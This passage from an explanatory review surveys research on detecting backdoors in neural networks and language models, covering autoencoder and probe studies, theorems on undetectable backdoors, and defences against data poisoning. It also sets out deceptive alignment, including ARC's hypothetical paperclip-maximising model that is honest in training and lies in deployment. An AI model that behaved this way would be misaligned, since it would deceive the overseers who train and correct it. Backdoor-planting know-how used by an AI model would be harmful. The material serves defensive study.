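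In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or about 100 million tokens of ordinary training text. To test whether these features controlled the language switch, they zeroed up to ten of them on triggered prompts and checked whether the switch stopped. They also added a feature's direction to the activations of clean English prompts and checked whether the model switched without the trigger.

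The table shows a strong autoencoder for each of three places in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add their outputs to the residual stream. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts.

| Trigger and place | F1 score as a detector | Triggered prompts continued in the target language, before → after removal | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature |
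|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 97% → 100% | 1% |
| French, feed-forward output | 1.00 | 98% → 98% | 2% |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 93% → 96% | 0% |
| German, feed-forward output | 1.00 | 94% → 90% | 0% |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 92% → 0% | 0% |

Every autoencoder in the table contained a nearly perfect detector, but only those on the residual stream contained features that controlled the behaviour. Their German features could stop the switch but not cause it. Antoun and colleagues attributed this to the training data being less than 1% German.

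The detection figures are far better than those of any run-time detector discussed above. The residual-stream feature for French found all 5,000 triggered prompts with a precision of 99.8%, which implies about ten false alarms in some 100 million tokens. But the trigger is a fixed phrase, so a text search would find it just as well. The comparison text also lacked made-up Latin phrases like those Lasnier and colleagues used, so the feature may respond to Latin more generally. It was in fact the best detector of both triggers among the features in its autoencoder.

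These results also depended on how often the trigger appeared in the autoencoders' training data. Triggered examples made up about 1% of that data in the results above. When they made up about 0.02%, closer to their share of the language models' training data, the median F1 score at layer 15 fell from 1.00 to 0.32 for French and 0.70 for German.

At the last layer, the best French feature activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from them. It mostly promoted common French words, and the model still switched to French when this feature and the other candidates were removed. By that layer, the model appears to have turned the trigger's signal into the same state that ordinary French output produces.

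### Features that several backdoors share

Gaperon's triggers have only one kind of effect. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give a fixed reply, misjudge sentiment, work only with a password or give dangerous advice to users in one country. They ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts, passed the activations of both through a sparse autoencoder, and ranked each feature i by its average change,

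Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model),

where zᵢ is the feature's strength.

They did this for three of the backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and kept the ten most changed features for each. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so chance can't explain the overlap.

The five features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to choose them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate by 96% for a sentiment backdoor, 79% for the country backdoor and 44% for the refusal backdoor. Suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing any one feature reduced its success rate by at most 42%.

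Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features represent a general switch from one mode of behaviour to another. A simpler possibility is that some of the features might change after any brief additional training, since all three backdoors used to choose them came from the same type of such training. Making the same comparison with a model given harmless extra training would help settle this. The autoencoders were also ready-made for the public models, so they describe a backdoored model in terms of features that the clean model already used and could miss mechanisms that were new to the backdoored model.

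The shared features worked only modestly well for detection. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to the others had average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.81 on six models. The AUROC was 0.52 on the weight-edited backdoor. The researchers also rebuilt Anthropic's yes-or-no probe, which had reached 99.3% on Anthropic's own sleeper agents. Their two versions averaged between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model.

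One backdoor was an exception and hardly activated the five shared features. Its training data linked the year 2027 to a single country, and the model then favoured that country in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The two features that controlled this behaviour concerned the country's language and affairs, so the backdoor seems to have relied on ordinary knowledge.

### Triggered requests that come to resemble harmless ones

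*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) compares how a backdoored version of Llama-2-7B-Chat represents harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. The triggered requests gradually became more like the harmless ones through the layers. At layer 1, they were close to the other harmful requests and far from the harmless ones. By layers 11 and 21, they had moved away from the harmful group and towards the harmless one. At layer 31, their cosine similarity was higher to harmless requests than to harmful ones.

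This is expected if late layers mostly reflect what the model is about to do. The model answers the triggered request, as it would a harmless one, but refuses the same request without the trigger.

A small number of neurons still behaved differently on triggered requests than on the other two groups. Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons cut the average attack success rate from 65% to about 3%. But the researchers located these neurons using strings they had found by searching for anything that made the model answer harmful requests. Most of those strings looked nothing like the planted triggers, so the neurons may affect whether the model refuses or complies with requests in general.

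### Unusual compared with what?

Whether a triggered input looks anomalous therefore depends on the layer a detector reads and the trusted inputs it compares against. Suppose one activation in Gaperon's last layer measures how French the output will be. It averages 0 on English prompts and 10 on French ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises it to 10. If the trusted prompts are all English, the triggered prompt lies ten standard deviations from their mean, and the detector flags it along with every genuine French prompt. If half are French, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 5.1, so the triggered prompt is less than one standard deviation away and the detector doesn't flag it.

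The choice of layer involves a similar tradeoff for harmful requests. At layer 31, a detector fitted to harmless prompts could miss a harmful request that contains the trigger. At layer 1, it would probably flag that request, but also every other harmful one.

Early layers look more promising for detecting Gaperon's trigger, because there the model has recognised the trigger but not yet turned it into ordinary French. Language models probably recognise many other fixed phrases in their early layers too, such as names and quotations, and none of these studies measured how far a trigger stands out from those. Detectors that follow an input through every layer, like that of Mo and colleagues, don't require choosing a layer, but they still need a comparison group.

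### What tracing can't show

The researchers in the Gaperon studies knew both the trigger and its effect. They needed the trigger to produce the run that activation patching copies from, and their score counts French words because they knew the model would write French. The studies give strong evidence for claim (a), that triggered inputs differ internally, and show where the differences are. They don't test claim (b), which concerns someone who has never seen the trigger.

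These studies also cover only one family of models, triggers that are fixed phrases, and an effect the models could already produce. Kulumba and colleagues left out the German trigger because its results were too noisy to interpret, and Antoun and colleagues couldn't train reliable autoencoders on the largest model. Lasnier and colleagues consider it an open question whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing mechanisms, though the convergence of harmful and harmless requests suggests that some do.

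Antoun and colleagues came closest to a blind search when they trained autoencoders on text without the trigger. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features still detected triggered prompts with F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. At layer 26, the best French score was 0.17. But the researchers identified these features by comparing triggered prompts with clean ones. A defender would have no triggered prompts to use for ranking the features, and some of the autoencoders have 131,072 features.

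## What theory says about the limits of detection

Every experiment described so far tested backdoors that somebody had planted. A theorem can also cover backdoors that nobody has built, because it applies to every attacker and defender who meet its conditions. Theorems are therefore well suited to evaluating claim (c), that a defender can find the difference even when the attacker has tried to hide it, but their conditions are often far from the way people train neural networks.

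### Models that no efficient test can tell apart

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company is dishonest. It returns a model that works well, but it keeps a secret key that lets it change any loan application slightly and get the answer it wants.

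The researchers define "undetectable" by comparing an honest training procedure with a dishonest one. The bank receives a model from one of the two, and the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can correctly guess which procedure produced the model noticeably more often than chance. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

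Black-box undetectability, the weaker form, means that a defender who can only send the model inputs and read its answers cannot detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability, the stronger form, means that a defender who has the complete model, including its weights, cannot detect it either.

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof uses digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, which even a defender who has the weights can't do.

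Such a defender may still notice that the model contains a signature check, and could then watch it at run time. The check would accept triggered inputs and practically nothing else, so this backdoor fits the original reply well. The theorem mainly limits defenders who see only the model's answers. Even without cryptography, these defenders have trouble finding rare triggers. If one test input in a million carries the trigger, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of encountering it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves worst-case lower bounds for this kind of search.

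The white-box theorem is much narrower. It covers random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company runs this method faithfully on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem assumes that at least one of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard even for quantum computers. Encryption designed to survive quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. If the theorem's assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, even with the weights and the training data.

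Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction with few non-zero entries in noisy data, is computationally hard. They call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore too broad when the defender has the weights of an ordinary deep network.

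The theorem also concerns only models at rest, meaning that the defender never sees a triggered input. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who had both a triggered input and its original could subtract one from the other and recover the key. The activations might also reveal the trigger. In an honest network of this type, similar inputs produce similar hidden activations, but this trigger reverses the sign of nearly all of them. A defender who had a trusted input close enough to the original would see that the triggered input's activations point the opposite way. This gives some support to Christiano and Xu's expectation that recognising a triggered input is much easier than finding a backdoor at rest.

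### Stronger versions from 2026

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the white-box result to deep networks. They need three conditions:

- the first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and training leaves it alone;
- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances very much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

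For such networks, any test's chance of flagging a backdoored model exceeds its chance of flagging an honest one by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, the difference is at most about one percentage point, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch the backdoored model at most about 2% of the time. The bound holds even for defenders with unlimited computing power, whereas the 2022 theorems cover only efficient ones.

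The backdoor is of a different kind, in which the trainer can change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. In one demonstration, researchers altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network's output for the altered picture was closer to its output for the original than its output for another boot was. Because the later layers roughly preserve distances, the activations after the first layer must have stayed close too. A detector that uses those activations would detect nothing unusual, despite the large change to the input. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims at the reverse case.

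Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, for the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the trainer's, so the key gives no real advantage.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) compares a backdoored model with a harmless reference model that computes the same function as the original on every input. If sparse PCA is hard, any efficient test that flags the backdoored model must flag the harmless one about as often. This result does not cover comparisons with the untouched original. A defender who had the original could presumably see that somebody had changed the weights, but not whether the change was harmful.

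### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study run-time detection, where a defender with the complete model must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They treat this as a game between an attacker and the defender. The models are functions that output 0 or 1, and both players know the class F from which the functions come.

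1. The defender commits to a detection algorithm, which the attacker knows.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from F.
3. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
4. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must answer differently from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of the inputs in D.
5. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
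6. The defender accepts or rejects, after drawing as many further inputs from D as it likes, each with the received function's answer.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the attacker's f* breaks the rule in step 4. Guessing wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some algorithm wins with at least that probability against every attacker. (Here ε measures how many ordinary answers the backdoor changes, and has nothing to do with the poison rate.)

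The random draw of the trigger in step 3 makes defence possible. Suppose F contains the functions that answer 1 on exactly one number between 1 and 1,000 and 0 on the rest. If the attacker knew beforehand that the trigger would be 417, it could choose an original function that answers 1 only on 417 and a backdoored one that answers 1 only on another number picked at random, such as 862. The backdoor would then change the answer on the trigger from 1 to the usual 0. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because in both it would receive a function that answers 1 on a single random number, together with an unrelated input on which the function answers 0. When the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen f, it almost never lands on the number where f answers 1.

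### Learning a second opinion

The defender can do better when the class of functions is less flexible. One measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can reach a confidence of at most 1 minus a constant multiple of VC × ε, or one half if that is larger. The defender can therefore be nearly certain exactly when ε is small compared with 1/VC.

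Flexibility helps the attacker because, if every pattern of answers is possible on a set of inputs, the attacker can reverse one answer and the new pattern will be as normal as the old one.

The defence that proves the other half of the theorem learns a fresh function from samples and compares it with the one received. For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and let F contain every function that outputs 1 on one unbroken run of numbers and 0 elsewhere, plus the function that always outputs 0. The VC dimension of F is 2, because a run can contain both, either one alone, or neither of any two numbers, but no run can contain the smallest and largest of three numbers without the middle one.

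Let ε be 0.1%, so that the attacker may change the answer to a single number. The original function always answers 0, and chance draws 417 as the trigger. The attacker picks the function that answers 1 on 417 alone. The defender, who receives this function and the input 417, takes four steps:

1. Draw 200 random numbers and note the function's answers.
2. Find the shortest run that contains every number answered with 1, or the empty run if there are none.
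3. Use that run to predict the answer for 417, and compare the prediction with the answer the function actually gives.
4. Repeat with fresh samples and reject if most of the predictions disagree.

A sample of 200 misses the number 417 about 82% of the time. The learned function then answers 0 where the received one answers 1, so a large majority of the votes go against the input. With the honest function, every vote agrees and the defender accepts. The samples have to be small because, if the defender drew 5,000 numbers each time, more than 99% of the samples would include 417 and the defender would learn the backdoor too.

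The defender makes mistakes at the edges of a run. Suppose the original function answers 1 from 300 to 700. The learned run usually starts a little late and ends a little early, so the defender tends to reject the clean inputs 300, 301, 302, 698, 699 and 700, a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. The attacker can plant a valid backdoor only if the trigger is 299, 300, 700 or 701, since changing the answer on 500 would mean changing at least 200 others. The defender catches 299 and 701 and misses 300 and 700. It wins about 99.6% of games with this original function, and the general proof guarantees 97%.

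The same guarantee is out of reach for a large network. If a network's VC dimension were ten million, a 97% guarantee from this proof would require a backdoor that changed at most one ordinary answer in five billion, and each round of learning would need a billion samples. Another important difference from the street-sign case is that the game's trigger is random, whereas the person who planted the yellow square chose it.

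### When the defender must work quickly

The general learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues ask what a defender can do in polynomial time when ε is small enough. A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, return a function that is almost always right. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the learn-and-compare method.

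Defence can also be easier than learning. The clearest example is a decision tree, which asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to follow the given input to its leaf and reject it if the leaf is too deep. A leaf 21 questions deep receives at most one input in 2²¹ (about two million), so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.05% of random inputs reach a leaf at least that deep.

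Suppose the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If both leaves were at most 20 questions deep, the trees would disagree on at least one input in 2⁴⁰, which is too many. So unless the trigger's leaf in the original tree was already more than 20 questions deep, its leaf in the backdoored tree must be. The defender only has to run the tree once, without learning a function or drawing samples.

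This is a proven case of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the check examines how the tree reached its answer. But the approach doesn't extend easily even to Boolean formulas, which combine bits with "and" and "or". A natural check would flag an input if some gate received a combination of values that is rare on random inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula, found by Thomas Read, that defeats this check. It differs from the original formula on only one input, yet every gate receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. A logically equivalent formula has a part that is true on the trigger and on almost nothing else. Whether the trace is visible depends on how the attacker writes the function, and a defender might have to rewrite it before the trace shows up. Detectors that check a network's activations one at a time could fail for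 the same reason.

Some classes of functions are rich enough that no efficient defence against backdoors exists. This has been proved for Boolean circuits whose size is polynomial in the length of the input, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker can change the circuit's answer on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the input's length in bits. Even with the backdoored circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can't detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing at random.

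This is the strongest known result against claim (c) at run time. It also applies to neural networks of unrestricted structure, because they can reproduce any Boolean circuit. The backdoor still leaves a trace, but finding it takes too much computation. The VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n, while ε is 2⁻ⁿ, so by the earlier theorem a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game.

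Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the theorem also holds for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n. This case matters because networks with a fixed number of layers are shallow in roughly this sense. They also describe 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others that defends against backdoors without detecting them. The defender uses only queries to the model to replace its answer on the given input with one that is accurate on average. This works efficiently for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial.

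### A planted pattern or a natural feature

The defender in the game knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and the class of allowed functions, but someone who has only a suspect training set may know neither. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that backdoor triggers can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features without assumptions about the training data. It supports this with examples rather than a proof. In one, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. In another, they left the training set unmodified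 and found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers have the same effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

The same set of pictures of cats in hats could come from an attacker or from a photographer who likes dressing up cats. A detector that sees only the pictures and labels must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Better statistics can't help, because the data doesn't show which of the two produced it.

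Every working detector therefore assumes something about the attack or the data. Khaddaj and colleagues list four assumptions that existing defences make:

- latent separability holds;
- the trigger has a particular form, such as a small size;
- poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones;
- the clean data contain enough strong, common features for the model to do without rare ones.

They propose another assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature improves, on average, when one more such example is added to the training set. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one instead.

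Under this assumption, detection is possible again in principle, because Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned examples are the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. The proof also requires a linear formula to predict accurately enough how the model's output on one example depends on which other examples were in the training set. Solving the problem exactly is too slow, so they used an approximate search. To fit the formula, they trained 100,000 small models for each experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10.

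The strength assumption seemed to hold in seven of the eight experiments. It failed when 5% of the training set carried a simple mislabelled trigger. Each model was trained on half the data, which included about 1,250 poisoned images. That was more than enough for the model to learn the trigger, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC of the strength estimate from 0.61 to 0.99.

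The defence raised the share of triggered images that the models classified correctly from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Another defence, built on the third assumption in the list, did slightly better in six of the eight experiments but reached only 71% in one. None of the eight used the adaptive poisoning of Qi and colleagues, whose weaker triggers might undermine the strength assumption.

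### Can ordinary training produce such a backdoor?

The undetectability theorems prove that models with undetectable backdoors exist and that an attacker with enough control can build them. In the white-box results, the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights. In the circuit theorem, the attacker writes the whole function. An attacker who only adds altered images to a training set has neither kind of control, and there is no reason to expect honest training to produce a cryptographic construction.

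A backdoor's trigger is a rule that decides which inputs set it off. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker works only through the labels of poisoned data, this rule cannot be both easy to install and impossible for a defender to work out. Training installs the rule by learning it from labelled examples, so a defender who has as many labelled examples can repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning of this kind can install it.

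Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the data grew, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The result concerns working out the rule from labelled examples of triggered and clean inputs, so it doesn't mean that defenders can find every poisoned backdoor. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem, and a defender who has never seen the trigger has no triggered examples. The proof also excludes attackers who choose training inputs from a different distribution than the one the backdoor will operate on, and attackers who edit the weights directly. People who download finished models are exposed to this second group, so in principle the white-box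 theorems matter most to them.

The theorems don't settle whether a backdoor can be detected in a particular network. They describe what becomes infeasible as the problem grows, but not how large a network must be before a patient defender can't find the backdoor. Some also need conditions that nobody would meet by accident. For example, a 2024 extension of the white-box results to some neural networks and language models requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

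Experiments can't rule such backdoors out either. If a published model contained a white-box undetectable backdoor, every efficient test would give practically the same results as on a clean model. A survey that found nothing therefore couldn't show whether these backdoors were common or absent. False-alarm rates have the same problem, because researchers measure them on models they assume are clean, such as the 13 used to test Microsoft's scanner.

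A client who can't detect a backdoor might still prevent one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The scheme also assumes that the client knows which procedure to ask for, and clients who pay for expertise usually don't.

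## From planted triggers to failures nobody planted

The detectors discussed so far were tested on backdoors that somebody had planted. Many safety researchers study such backdoors because they worry that ordinary training, with no attacker involved, might produce a model that behaves well almost everywhere but very badly in some rare situation. They hope that if a planted backdoor leaves a trace inside a network, such a failure will too.

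### The argument by analogy

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoors to an especially worrying possible failure, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system reasons about its training objective and performs well on it until it finds clues that it is no longer in training. ARC calls those clues defection triggers. The deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored one, a well-behaved model to the clean original, and the defection trigger to the yellow square on the stop sign. In both cases, the two models behave alike on typical inputs and very differently when the trigger is present.

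ARC's 2022 proposal describes a hypothetical model that predicts videos but aims to produce as many paperclips as possible. In training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it needs to do so to survive. In deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Christiano admits that both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but he hopes that different mechanisms explain them. In training, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In deployment, they vary with what is useful for the model to claim. A detector that could tell these mechanisms apart would let the owner shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged input.

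The theorem about the game between attacker and defender seems to help with failures nobody planted. Training would correct a model that misbehaved on more than a tiny share of its training inputs, so any remaining misbehavior is probably rare enough for a defender with unlimited computing time to win. But ARC doubts that the defender's strategy would work on a deceptive model. The game uses a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger for defecting depends on its own careful reasoning. The strategy also involves training a fresh model to compare with the first, and the fresh model could become deceptive for the same reasons.

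Developers have one advantage over people who download a backdoored model, because they can observe the whole training process. ARC points out that its otherwise undetectable backdoor is easy to detect with the attacker's secret key, and suggests that information about how a model was trained might play a similar role.

### Why a planted backdoor may be the easy case

An experimenter who plants a backdoor trains the model to react to one cue, so the model often learns a short, strong link between that cue and the behaviour. Anthropic left open whether its sleeper-agent probe would also detect deception that nobody planted. A 2025 paper, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, suggests that models with planted backdoors may have been too simple a test.

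An unplanted failure might also come from the same reasoning as the good behaviour. The paperclip model is honest in training and dishonest in deployment for the same reason, to get more paperclips, so a detector that compared its motives in the two settings would find no difference. The detector would have to pick up a change in how the model pursues its aim, but a harmless model also changes its approach in new circumstances.

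According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), deception would be easiest to detect if some feature had to activate whenever the model deceived, whether that feature caused the deception or was only a side effect. By default, though, the paper expects simpler kinds of deception to each have their own mechanism, which would make detection harder. It also argues that current models need to write out long chains of thought to carry out complicated plans. If so, a monitor that reads their text might catch the more elaborate kinds of deception.

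Testing a detector is also harder when nobody planted the failure. Someone who planted a backdoor can produce as many triggered inputs as a test needs. If an unplanted failure occurs on one prompt in a million, a tester would need about 100 million prompts to collect 100 cases, and would have to recognise each one. Even then, the tester couldn't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model produced it through an unusual internal process.

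ARC proposed a partial workaround for this, using behaviours that ordinary models already produce in more than one way. For example, when a model writes a story in which a character answers a question wrongly, the model may be unable to answer correctly, or it may be able to but predict that the character wouldn't know the answer. Researchers could treat the first mechanism as normal and check whether a detector flags the second.

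### Quirky language models

EleutherAI's "quirky" models lie somewhere between a simple backdoor and an unplanted failure. Researchers trained them to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. The name works as a trigger, but Bob's answers vary with the question and are sometimes right, so a reader can't recognise them at a glance.

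In the original version, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned the quirk strongly. EleutherAI then noticed that a detector could get a perfect score by checking which name was in the prompt. Its researchers created varied sets of Alice-like and Bob-like names, and used different Alice-like names in the trusted data and the tests. This made detection harder on some tasks. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions on Mistral 7B, an open language model, using the Mahalanobis distance. With more names, detection improved only on modular addition and got much worse on many tasks. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognising a name rather than an unusual way of answering.

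Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included arithmetic, the populations and hemispheres of cities, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind, so a detector had to handle harder questions and unfamiliar names as well as Bob.

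They combined several kinds of measurement with several ways of scoring them:

- the activations themselves, or the features a sparse autoencoder finds in them;
- attribution, an estimate of how far the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would shift if one attention head's output were replaced, for instance by its average;
- the effect of such replacements on a probe that predicts the model's answer;
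- a probe that separates common misconceptions from true statements, inspired by Anthropic's;
- how much the model's answer changes when the prompt repeats the question and suggests that the answer might be no.

For most of these, the score was either the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data or the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest neighbours.

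The table gives AUROCs for detectors that learned from trusted data alone, with their scores combined across layers.

| Task | Average detector, Mistral | Average detector, Llama | Best detector, Mistral | Best detector, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
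| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but no detector was effective on every task and model. Some of Llama's low scores are weak evidence about detection, because Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions about hemispheres, science and sentence pairs. Both models had learned to do so for sentiment, yet no detector scored above 0.760 on that task.

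The column for the best detector also overstates how well the method would work in practice, since a defender wouldn't know in advance which detector to pick. On Mistral, the local outlier factor applied to attribution was the best detector for sentence pairs, at 0.957, while the same score applied to activations got 0.513. On sentiment, activations did better, at 0.658 compared with 0.432 for attribution. The misconception probe averaged 0.642 across Mistral's tasks, far below what Anthropic's probe reached on sleeper agents, and rewording the question gave 0.506.

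Running several detectors did not provide independent evidence. Across tasks and layers, Mahalanobis distance results correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations, and at 0.99 with a count of autoencoder features never seen in the trusted data. Attribution results were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations did not improve detection.

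Access to a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs improved detection. The best detector with this access adapted SPECTRE and estimated normal variation from the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best detectors that used only trusted data. On Mistral's sentiment task it reached 0.975. However, the batch contained many examples of Bob's single method, whereas it would contain few or no examples of a rare failure.

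Detection was generally worse where switching names changed the model's answers less. This matters for unplanted failures because they may not change behaviour much. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may serve as weak signals in low-stakes uses. They warn that their tasks and triggers are simple and artificial, so performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

### Weaknesses in models that nobody poisoned

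In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for triggers in 56 downloaded models that nobody had tampered with, mostly image classifiers. They searched each model for a fixed change to the input that would push most inputs towards a wrong label. They found 315 of these "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a film review classifier, the single word "tomatoes" flipped about 90% of the labels.

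Dataset composition seems to be the main cause. Triggers that the researchers found using three image classifiers also worked on other classifiers trained on the same data, in most cases more than 70% of the time, even when the networks had a different design. This agrees with the tennis-ball example from the theory section.

Tao and colleagues then tried two of the earliest detectors on image classifiers. They tested STRIP, the blending test, on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images with a natural trigger, at a 1% false-alarm rate. STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the triggered images on only three of 20 models when the triggers were altered pixels that worked on any image. Its miss rate was that low on one model for pixel triggers that worked on one class, and on no models for triggers that changed an image's overall style.

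Activation clustering did no better. The researchers gave it sets of clean images and sets that mixed clean and triggered ones. Their silhouette scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that a planted trigger is a foreign feature, such as a coloured patch, that the model has learned to respond to, while a natural trigger uses features the model normally relies on. Blending an image with other pictures dilutes those features, and the resulting activations look like those of clean images.

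The results show that a model can have backdoor-like behaviour without the internal separation that these detectors need. They are weaker evidence about accidental failures, because the researchers searched for the triggers, and most of the patterns they found would be unlikely to appear in an ordinary picture. The two detectors date from 2018 and 2019, and later ones that follow an input through all the layers might do better.

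EleutherAI ran a related test on adversarial images, which an attacker alters to fool a normally trained classifier. The Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such changes. This may be because changes that fool a robust classifier have to resemble real features of the wrong class, which would produce more ordinary activations.

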